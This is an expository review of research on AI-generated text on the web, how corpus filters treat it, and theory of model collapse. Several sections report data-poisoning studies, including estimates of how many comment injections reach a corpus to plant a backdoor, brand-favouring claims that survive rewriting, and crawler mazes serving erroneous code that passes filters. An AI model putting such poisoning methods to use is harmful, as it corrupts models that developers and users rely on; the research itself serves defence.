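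Word counts provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and 2026 on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Words typical of chatbot writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also roughly doubled, but nearly all of that increase came before mid-2024. After the rise in these words ended, the share of .com pages flagged by the detector more than doubled. Newer models may use these words less often, so counts of particular words are a poor way to track AI text over several years.

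### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% and Pew's of 10% come from the same archive, a month apart, and both depend mainly on Open Pangram. Pew's restriction to English pages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is even higher, at 32.8%.

Part of the gap arises because Pew reports the share of pages flagged as AI-generated without correcting for AI pages that were missed. Applying the error rates from the example above would raise Pew's figure from 10% to 15%.

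The two studies also gave the detector different material. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and removed menus and similar clutter from the rest. Leaving out short pages raises the share of pages with AI text because, by their estimate, 30% of long pages contain it but only 15% of short ones do. Pew set no minimum length, and it chose its own cut-off for the detector's score so that its results would resemble those of a commercial Pangram model.

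Visokay and colleagues say their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of English pages if they included every page and skipped the cleaning. They write that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range. The different cut-offs may explain the remaining gap.

The higher estimate is a more relevant guide to what a reader or an AI developer will find in substantial web text. Neither study covers private pages, apps or most social media.

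### Faster growth while new articles level off

Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. But the share of all web pages that contain AI text has grown faster since then. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

These findings can both be true. If the total number of pages stays the same, then

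yearly change in the AI share = t × (a − d)

where t is the share of pages replaced in a year, a is the AI share of the pages that people add, and d is the AI share of the pages that disappear.

AI's share of all web pages can keep growing after its share of new pages levels off, and can grow faster than it did at the start. Suppose a web has 100 pages, and people replace 20 old human-written pages with new ones every year. If AI writes 20% of the new pages in the first year, 45% in the second and 50% in every later year, the number of AI pages grows by 4 in the first year, 9 in the second and 10 a year after that.

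The real figures fit this pattern fairly well. If Graphite's share rose steadily between the dates it reports, AI produced an average of about 34% of new articles from February 2023 to January 2025, and about 50% since. Graphite covers only English, so its figures should be compared with those for English-only pages, where AI text spread by 6.7 points a year in the first period. If only human pages disappeared and turnover stayed the same, growth should have risen to 6.7 × 50 / 34, or about 10 points a year, and Visokay and colleagues estimate 10.8. Both periods would imply that people replace about a fifth of English pages each year.

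However, this depends on which pages disappear. If the pages that disappeared contained as much AI text as the rest of the web, the predicted growth would be only about 7 points a year, and something else would have to explain the acceleration. Site owners may be using AI to rewrite existing pages, or to write product descriptions and other pages that Graphite doesn't count. An unnoticed rise in human text wrongly flagged as AI could also explain some of the acceleration.

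AI's share of all web pages can't keep growing at this rate for long if its share of new pages stays at half. As AI pages become more common, they will also make up more of the pages that disappear, so growth would slow as the share approached 50%.

Graphite suggests that new AI articles levelled off because publishers found that they did poorly in search results. It cites its own separate study, which found that such articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Graphite sells advice on search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the question. But the explanation fits spammers' incentives, since even a nearly free article isn't worth posting if nobody finds it.

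### Central and peripheral websites

AI text is most common on websites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are, and then sorted the ranked sites into six groups.

The most central group contains 0.001% of sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. About 11.6% of its pages contain AI text. In the least central group, which contains 90% of sites, 27.5% of pages do. The gap hardly changes after adjusting for language, page length and type of web address.

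The two least central groups also account for about 79% of the growth since December 2021, though much of this is because they hold about 71% of the pages. With group sizes held fixed, the AI share rose by 24 percentage points in these two groups and by 16 percentage points in the other four.

These sites are not necessarily spam. Visokay and colleagues' examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A small business without a professional writer has good reason to let a chatbot write its web page, and the page may be accurate.

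Well-linked sites still tend to have less AI text, so a search engine or AI developer that favours them will probably collect a smaller share of it than the overall estimate of 24%. The estimated share also varies by domain, from about 6% on .edu and .gov sites to 29.5% on .com sites. Pew's uncorrected figures are much lower but show the same pattern, with about one in ten .com pages flagged and about one in a hundred .edu and .gov pages.

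### Diversity, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web changed as AI text spread. For each of 33 monthly samples, they compared the amount of AI text with measures of the pages' content and style.

Web pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between pairs of AI pages was 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for human pages. Both numbers are small because most pairs of web pages are unrelated.

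Some of this difference may come from what people use AI to write about. If AI pages are mostly advertising, they will be more alike than a mixture of diaries, recipes and council minutes, whoever writes them. Ziv and colleagues avoided this problem in their hotel-review experiment by comparing AI and human reviews of the same stays, and they still found that the AI reviews were more alike.

Tone changed more, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human ones. Advertising could again explain part of the gap.

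Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text and factual errors, uniform writing style, padding or a lack of links to other sites. Most of the Americans they surveyed expected AI to have made facts less reliable and writing styles more uniform.

The accuracy result is weak evidence that AI has done no harm. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the study covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. They could also answer that there wasn't enough evidence to judge a claim, and the study did not count those claims as errors. An invented detail about an obscure company could easily go uncounted this way.

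The comparison by month also makes modest effects hard to detect. With 33 months, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for uniform style was 0.24, and this test would usually miss a real effect of that size. The significant correlations could have other causes, because anything that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the spread of AI text. The direct comparisons of AI and human pages are therefore more informative than the monthly trends.

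### The forecast of 90% by 2026

A 2022 report from the EU police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That estimate was far too high for text on web pages. AI text appears on about a quarter of pages with enough text to test, and in about half of new English articles, where it is most common.

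The forecast would have been hard to meet even if people had stopped writing for the web. If a fifth of pages are replaced each year, as the English figures suggest, and every new page since the start of 2023 had come from AI, AI-generated pages would still make up no more than 80% of the total at the end of 2026. However, the forecast covered all online content, and none of the four studies measured images, video or social media posts.

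## What reaches a training corpus

Developers discard most of what Common Crawl archives before they train a language model on it. The AI share of the web is therefore not the AI share of a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first trains. If a is the AI share of the pages that enter a filter, and AI pages are r times as likely to pass as human pages, the AI share of the pages that pass is

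a × r / (a × r + 1 − a)

Suppose AI text makes up 24% of the pages at the start. If AI pages are twice as likely as other pages to pass a filter, their share rises to 39%, and if they are half as likely, it falls to 14%. These ratios multiply from one filter to the next, so even a 20% advantage at each of five filters would raise the share from 24% to 44%.

### From web page to clean text

Developers first extract the main text of each page and drop menus and other clutter. Extraction programs work from a page's layout, so they probably treat AI and human text alike. The text's position on the page matters more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of the comments they inserted into archived pages survived extraction, while the content of automatically placed adverts did not reach the extracted text.

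A language filter then keeps pages that a small model rates as likely to be in English, or whatever language the developer wants. Fluent AI text should pass easily, since even nonsense can. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a page of computer-generated gibberish in FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, whose language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Keeping only English pages also raises the AI share because AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

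Heuristic rules remove pages that are very short or very long, contain few letters, or repeat themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, reports that such rules, together with a list of banned web addresses and a language filter, cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion.

AI text usually has complete sentences and ordinary punctuation, so it should do well under these rules, but the evidence is indirect. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) applied the rules of Dolma, another public corpus, to English pages with enough text to judge. About 79% of pages from 2014 passed, compared with 85% of pages from 2020 to 2026, though the web changed in many other ways between those dates. Among the sites classified from 2026, using only pages that had passed Dolma's rules, about a fifth were mostly AI-written, so the rules don't keep AI text out.

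### Removing duplicates

Pipelines usually look for near-duplicates by comparing short sequences of words. The settings in Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a project that trained French-English models, show how this works. A program converts each document's 13-word sequences into 16 groups of eight numbers. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the documents have a share s of their sequences in common, the chance of this is

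1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

Deduplication has a 95% chance of flagging two documents that share 80% of their 13-word sequences, but only a 6% chance if they share 50%. A spammer who posts the same article on 1,000 sites will lose nearly all the copies. One who has a model write 1,000 different versions may keep most of them, because separately written articles rarely share many of these sequences.

Some tools serve generated pages to crawlers, and deduplication removes few of these pages when the text is fresh. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it removed only 16 of 525 pages from two tools that generated fresh text. Another website reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so its 179 archived pages contained only 55 distinct documents.

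Some pipelines also remove documents with similar meanings, which could count against AI text. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write comments on YouTube videos, then ran these and real comments from 2018 and 2019 through typical pretraining filters, including this one. The filters kept the largest shares of human comments and of comments from a mixture of models that each had a different aspect of the video to discuss. Comments from a single model were less varied, and the filters removed a larger share of them. Filtering by meaning might therefore remove a larger share of text from one popular chatbot than of human text, though comments are a poor stand-in for articles.

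### Why quality classifiers may favour AI text

Many developers next use a quality classifier, a small model that scores every remaining document, and keep only those with high scores. This can improve the trained model. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value, did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on any other openly accessible web dataset.

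The classifier for DCLM, another public corpus, learned to recognize "good" text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Its "bad" examples were general web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that reused this classifier and added a second one whose "good" examples also included synthetic text.

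Such a classifier judges a document mainly by its words and short phrases. In simplified form, each phrase multiplies the odds that the document is good by

P(phrase | good examples) / P(phrase | ordinary web pages)

If a phrase such as "let's break this down" appears in 2% of the good examples and 0.5% of ordinary pages, it quadruples the estimated odds that a page belongs with the good examples, whether or not the explanation that follows is correct. When a model wrote many of the good examples, its typical phrases tend to raise a page's score.

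AI influences FineWeb-Edu's classifier through the grades used to train it. The language model Llama 3 graded a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the classifier, a smaller model, learned to predict those grades.

Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and compared how four classifiers ranked them. The questions came from three benchmarks, which are standard tests of language models' abilities. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from two of the benchmarks in the top 5% of documents. If a developer kept only that top 5%, any such questions that had leaked onto the web would become about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the questions high, while Godey and colleagues' own did not.

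This experiment shows that some classifiers reward short questions with clear, reasoned answers. People wrote the benchmark questions, so the result is not evidence that the classifiers reward AI authorship. Chatbots often write in this format too, so their text may benefit, but that is an inference.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tried gave the rewrites higher average scores than the originals.

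| Classifier | Average score of originals | Average score of rewrites | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

With a pass mark of 3, rewriting would get roughly 5 to 7% of the documents the classifier had rejected accepted. Part of the problem is the AI grades the classifiers learned from. When people graded 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed a lot with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

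The rewrites differed from the originals in both authorship and style. To separate these effects, researchers would also need people to write Wikipedia-style versions, or a model to rewrite pages without changing their style. In the YouTube experiment, where models imitated ordinary comments, AI and human text received similar educational scores. The classifiers therefore seem to give higher scores to a polished, explanatory style that models produce easily, rather than to AI text in general.

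### Mixing weights

In the last step, developers choose how often training will draw on each source or document. No study has compared how this step affects AI and human web text, and common practices could favor either. Godey and colleagues used classifier scores for both filtering and weighting, so any bias in the classifier could affect the mix twice. But their English source also gave more weight to documents that had many copies on the web before duplicates were removed, so an AI article that nobody reposted would get no extra weight from this rule.

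### Nonsense pages served to crawlers

Some opponents of AI companies' data collection run crawler mazes, programs that answer a crawler with an endless series of linked, generated pages. Others use services that supply readable text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl archived 564 distinct generated documents from three of them.

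The researchers then rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three public text corpora and measured how much of each kind of text passed the filters. Nepenthes is a maze for web crawlers, and Poison Fountain is a service that supplies text with errors.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
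| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The last row understates the pass rate for real English pages, because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the pages that passed FineWeb's filters were in English, about 31% of English pages passed, ten times the rate for the maze pages.

Zhang and colleagues also searched the released FineWeb corpus. The two crawls they scanned contained 36 archived maze pages, so a 3.0% survival rate would leave about one. They found one among more than 443 million documents.

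Nepenthes generates each word from the few words before it, so its text looks normal for a phrase or two and then makes no sense. A language model writes far more coherently, so the 3.0% is a poor guide to how often ordinary AI articles survive. The finding is more useful as evidence that the filters mostly check form. Of the maze pages that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed, although the text was equally meaningless.

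Whether text reaches a training corpus depends on the whole filtering pipeline, not only its classifier. DCLM's classifier accepted 42.6% of text from the Poison Fountain service, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Yet almost none of the service's text survived the full DCLM pipeline, mostly because an earlier rule requires most words to contain a letter. That rule also removes genuine technical documentation.

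Code filters did even less to stop the errors. People found defects in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples they checked, but 93.6% of its code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public project for training code models, compared with 95.0% of genuine code from GitHub. The faulty code would reach such filters only if somebody uploaded it to the public repositories where these projects collect code.

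### Flooding meant to influence models

A propagandist doesn't need a website to get text into a corpus, because many sites accept comments. Graf and colleagues simulated such a campaign by replacing comments in archived pages with short questions and answers of their own. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would reach the corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Here 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the remaining filters. Genuine comments survived those filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

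Graf and colleagues cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a particular trigger. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into a corpus. If the attacker skipped pages without comments, about 6,300 would be enough. The real number is probably higher, since the estimate ignores moderators and login requirements and counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. The crawler would also have to collect the pages after the attacker had posted.

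Graf and colleagues trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on data in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the text was planted to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became more likely to favour the chosen company, but later training on ordinary conversations removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. The rewriting removed the signal from crude attacks, such as strings of gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, because a model that preserves what a document says preserves those claims too.

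Someone who runs a network of websites has more control than a commenter because they can choose a format that passes the filters and have a model write each article from scratch. The researchers He and Govindan found that many mostly AI-written sites share an owner. However, these sites sold goods and services more often than other sites, so shared ownership alone does not indicate propaganda.

Such a network can also influence chatbots without entering any training data. When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, it can read an article published that morning, which no corpus filter has checked. In He and Govindan's study of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, the top 20 results included a mostly AI-written site about two thirds of the time. Some search models also favour AI text, which affects what a chatbot finds rather than what enters a corpus. Huang and colleagues traced this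 bias to the models' training labels.

A chatbot that repeats a network's false claim may have found it through a web search rather than learned it in training. To establish that the claim came from training, researchers would have to ask again with web search turned off and compare the answer with that of a model trained before the articles appeared. The remedies also differ, because a search engine can drop a bad site within hours, while a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from the site.

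### Screening for AI text

Curators, the people who assemble training data, could try to measure AI text before using a collection. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score that needs no examples labelled as AI. It uses three measurements: how varied the words are, how quickly phrases become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI text should have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The score is

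s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the list of measurements for the collection, μ is their average in text known to be human, and Σ describes how they vary together in that text. A high score means that the collection is unusual compared with human writing.

The main test used only 36 collections of 20 documents each, which Myakala and colleagues made by mixing a few clean sentences with repetitive templates they had written by hand. The score correlated at 0.93 with the share of template text, but word variety alone did better, at 0.97, because the templates repeated the same words.

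In a test with text from real language models, the chance that a generated document scored higher than a human-written one ranged from 82% to 96%, depending on the model. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the models had at most 135 million parameters, so their text was much worse than that of current chatbots. Myakala and colleagues did not compare the score with existing detectors.

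They also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. It didn't, because the model had already learned nearly all the tested facts from the contaminated collection. Removing three quarters of the text deleted some genuine documents, and the model then learned fewer facts. Computing the score took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens (words or pieces of words), although graphics chips might make it much faster.

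Judging whole websites looks more practical. He and Govindan ran a detector on 15 pages from each site and classified the site by the spread of the scores. In tests, the method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human sites and missed about 2% of AI sites. With only one page per site, it missed 15% of AI sites. But only about 9% of the sites they sampled from Common Crawl had 15 suitable pages. The free detector they used also often fails on text from the newest models.

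### What other defences give up

Curators can avoid nearly all AI text by using only pages archived before 2022. They need the archived copies because site owners may have rewritten the pages since. A model trained only on this text would have no information about later events, laws or software, and the supply of such text can't grow.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models trained on raw Common Crawl text will eventually outperform those trained on filtered text, but this could take up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Its experiments used text from before 2023, which probably contains little AI writing, so the projection may not hold for newer crawls. If the projection is right, curators with enough computing power could at least use all of the older text.

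Licensed and hand-picked sources offer recent text from known publishers, but they cost money and cover much less. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Copyright concerns led Godey and colleagues to leave out a well-known collection of books, and they suspect that the omission hurt their models on a test drawn from that collection. Publishers can also run AI-written articles, so a licence doesn't guarantee human text.

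Curators may have to license more of their text. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that over 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If carefully edited sites block crawlers and spam sites don't, the share of AI-generated text in the open crawl will rise.

Curators can also give more weight to sources with less AI text, such as .edu and .gov sites or the most central websites. Pew Research Center also found signs of AI writing about half as often on .org pages as on .com pages. However, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the most central sites hold only 2.7% of the pages with enough text to test. A curator who used only these sites would still have AI text on about one page in nine, and would lose most of what small businesses, local organisations and individuals write about themselves.

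Curators could also replace a classifier that rewards textbook-style answers. Godey and colleagues trained theirs to judge accuracy, clarity and general usefulness instead. An AI judge rated their models' writing above that of comparable models, but the models scored lower than most on benchmarks. Other training choices may have contributed to the lower scores, but developers who compete on benchmarks have little reason to adopt this approach.

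## Model collapse in theory

AI text that passes a developer's filters helps train a model whose own output may end up in the next model's training data. Researchers call the damage this loop can do "model collapse". The best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024; first preprint 2023), distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

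### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error occurs because every data set is finite, so it never matches the source exactly. Expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, for example when a single bell curve has to describe two separate clusters. Training error occurs when the learning procedure doesn't find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data. These errors compound because each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output, including its errors, and then adds its own.

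Sampling error alone is enough to remove rare cases. If an item has probability q, the chance that it is missing from M samples is

(1 − q)^M

Suppose a model learns surnames from a list of 1,000 people and then generates a new list of 1,000. A surname with a 1% share has a 0.004% chance of being missing from the new list, but one with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance. If each later model learns only from the previous model's list, it gives any missing surname a probability of zero, so the name never returns. Eventually only one surname is left, and each surname's chance of being that one equals its share of the original list.

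Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred 100,000 times is therefore safe from sampling error for far more generations than anyone will train language models this way, while a word that occurred twice could disappear almost at once.

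### The simplest case

Suppose someone fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to n numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. They draw n new numbers from the curve, fit another curve to these, and repeat. After t rounds, the expected variance is

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

The variance shrinks because maximum likelihood measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average is. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original with n = 100, compared with 99% with n = 10,000.

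A typical run loses more variance than the expected value suggests. With n = 100, its variance falls to about 13% of the starting value after 100 rounds, and a few runs with much higher variance pull up the average.

Statisticians can correct the bias in the estimated variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov and colleagues used this correction in their theorem about normal distributions. The expected variance then stays the same, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage, so a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original variance.

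In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that collapse occurs in such examples unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data are kept. If the sample size in the maximum-likelihood example starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original.

### Replacing and accumulating data

In the replace set-up, each generation trains only on the newest model's output. The examples so far all use this set-up, as does the mathematical part of Shumailov and colleagues' article. The article originally misprinted this assumption, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the error. In the accumulate set-up, each generation trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

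Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from n real examples with d features each. Its expected error, apart from the noise that no model could predict, is

E₁ = σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, the numbers that the model learns to predict. The model then labels the same n examples, with fresh noise added, to produce the next batch of data. After t generations, the errors are

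replace: E₁ × t

accumulate: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the newest batch is only 1/t of the accumulated data. The noise in that batch therefore shifts the model 1/t as far as it would if the model trained on the batch alone, and adds 1/t² as much squared error.

Accumulated data sets are also bigger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third set-up, in which each generation trains only on the newest model's output, but on as much data as an accumulated set would hold. The error then grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the errors as multiples of E₁.

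| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing data sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data therefore matters more than having a lot of data. But a bounded error can still be harmful. A developer who discarded all 99 synthetic batches and used only the original data would have an error of 1 instead of 1.63. One who had collected 99 more batches of real data would have an error of about 0.01.

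The proof assumes that the real data follow a linear rule and that each model fits its data perfectly, so it leaves out expressivity error and training error, which may matter in practice. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on accumulated pictures of faces, the error rose slowly from one generation to the next, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

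Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound from linear regression to a large class of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, as long as the data sets are large. The bound holds even though the original data make up only 1/t of the total by generation t. But Dey and Donoho also assume that the model has the right form for the data, so their result again covers only sampling error. It does not establish that a language model trained on accumulated web text would stay within 1.64 times its original error.

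### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model trained on real and synthetic data in fixed proportions keeps improving as the dataset grows. They too used linear regression, but assumed that synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from real ones.

A model that can't tell the two kinds of data apart settles on a compromise between the rules. If a share p of the data is synthetic, then with unlimited data the model ends up a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. Since the error is squared, it can't fall below

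error floor = p² × D

where D is the error of a model that has learned the synthetic rule perfectly.

The floor can be very low. It is 0.01% of D if 1% of the data are synthetic, and about 6% of D if 24% are. But developers rely on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which error falls as they add data or make models larger, and any floor eventually ends that improvement. Suppose D is 1, the synthetic share is 1%, and the error from limited data is 1,000 divided by the number of examples. With a million examples, that error is 0.001, and the floor of 0.0001 hardly matters. With 100 million, it is only 0.00001, so collecting more examples would barely reduce the total error.

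Giving synthetic data less weight lowers the floor but removes it only if the weight shrinks to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic rule is far from the real one. The pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, though the floor doesn't disappear.

The theorem's definition of synthetic data is very broad and includes any data that follow a different rule from the real data. Human labels from a badly worded questionnaire would produce the same floor. The theorem is therefore about training on data with a lasting bias, and it applies to AI text only to the extent that AI text has such a bias.

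This is also why the theorem doesn't contradict the π²/6 bound.

| | Accumulate, in linear regression | Strong model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | Number of generations | Amount of data |
| Synthetic share | Rises towards 100% | Fixed |
| Why synthetic data are wrong | Earlier models had limited data | A fixed difference between the rules |
| Result | Error at most 1.64 × E₁ | Error at least p² × D |

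In the accumulate set-up, synthetic labels are wrong only because the models that produced them learned from limited data. If every generation had ten times as many examples, E₁ would fall to about a tenth of its value, and the bound would fall with it. In strong model collapse, the difference between the rules stays the same however much data there is.

The two results also use different standards of success. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the data set grows. The accumulate set-up meets only the first standard, because after 100 generations the model has 100 times as much data as at the start but a larger error.

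Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, found that changing the order of training examples can remove the error floor. They studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each example and is closer to how developers train neural networks. The error floor was the same size as before when real and synthetic examples came in random order, but it disappeared when the model trained on all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards. This is because enough training on real data gradually erases what the model learned from the wrong rule.

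Training on synthetic data before real data helps only if it gives the model a better starting point, and the developer needs to know which examples are real. Web curators could approximate this by saving pages from before 2022 for the end of training, but the model would then finish on outdated text.

### Truncated tails and scaling laws

Synthetic data can also disrupt a scaling law by leaving out rare cases, which make up the tail of a distribution. Much of the benefit of more data comes from reaching further into that tail, and generated text often has a shorter tail than human text even before any model is retrained on it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that common settings for generating text cut off rare cases. For example, a low temperature makes a model favour its most likely next words.

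Suppose a model answers questions by recalling facts from its training data, and the k-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/k². A model trained on 10,000 facts drawn at random from human text would fail on about 0.7% of questions. With a million facts, it would fail on about 0.07%, so 100 times as much data cuts the error to a tenth.

Now suppose the training text comes from a generator that mentions only the 100 most common facts. With 10,000 examples, the model would fail on about 0.8% of questions, hardly worse than before. With a million, it would still fail on the 0.6% of questions that are about the missing facts. The problem becomes obvious only with a lot of data, so it would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

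Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such effects in *A Tale of Tails*. Depending on the set-up, improvement can stop, the scaling law can get worse with each generation, or a model can lose skills. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise this work as showing that enough real data restores the improvement, while no amount of purely synthetic data can. In the example, a modest amount of human text that mentions the missing facts would help more than another million generated examples.

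### When real data keep arriving

The π²/6 bound assumes that nobody adds any real data after the first generation. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when each new batch mixes real and synthetic data. In its simplest example, a learner estimates an average. In each round after the first, a share p of the new data comes from a model centred on the learner's latest estimate, and the rest from the real source. The learner can't tell which data is real, so it averages everything collected so far.

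Their formula gives the following squared errors after 100 rounds, compared with the error after the first round.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 25% | about 2% |
| 75% | about 27% |
| 100% | 163% |

The last row repeats the accumulate result. In the other rows, the error keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off as in strong model collapse, because the synthetic data become more accurate as the learner does. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at the normal rate, in proportion to the number of rounds. If more than half is synthetic, improvement becomes steadily slower. When the synthetic share is high enough, the learner would do better to give the original data extra weight.

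A classifier trained partly on its own labels can go permanently wrong. Suppose a model learns whether mushrooms are poisonous, and one rare species makes up 1 in n of the examples. This species has roughly a 37% chance of being missing from the first n examples, in which case the model may wrongly classify it as safe. In later rounds, each new example of the species carries the model's own label with probability p and the correct label otherwise. Training selects the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data, so the model keeps misclassifying the species for as long as its wrong labels outnumber the correct ones.

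If the synthetic share p is below one half, correct labels eventually catch up. If p is above one half, the chance that wrong labels outnumber correct ones from the first new example onward is 2p − 1. With a synthetic share of 75%, that chance is 50%. The problem would be hard to see in average accuracy because it affects only one rare species.

Amin and colleagues proved that other learning methods avoid this, whatever the share of synthetic data, as long as some real data keep arriving. One method compares each new label with the answer the previous model would have given. If the two differ, the label must be real. This works because the learner knows which model produced the synthetic labels. Someone who finds a mistake on a web page can't know whether a person wrote it or, if not, which model did.

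Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each generation trains on a mixture of fresh real data and the latest model's output, without keeping older data. If a share p of the mixture is synthetic, the contribution of an error made m generations ago shrinks by a factor of

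p^(2m)

When a fraction p of the training data is synthetic and the rest is real, mixing in the real data multiplies the difference between the training data and the real data by p. The measure of error squares that difference, so each generation multiplies an earlier error by p². After ten generations, an error has practically disappeared if 50% of the data is fresh, but about 12% of it remains if only 10% is fresh.

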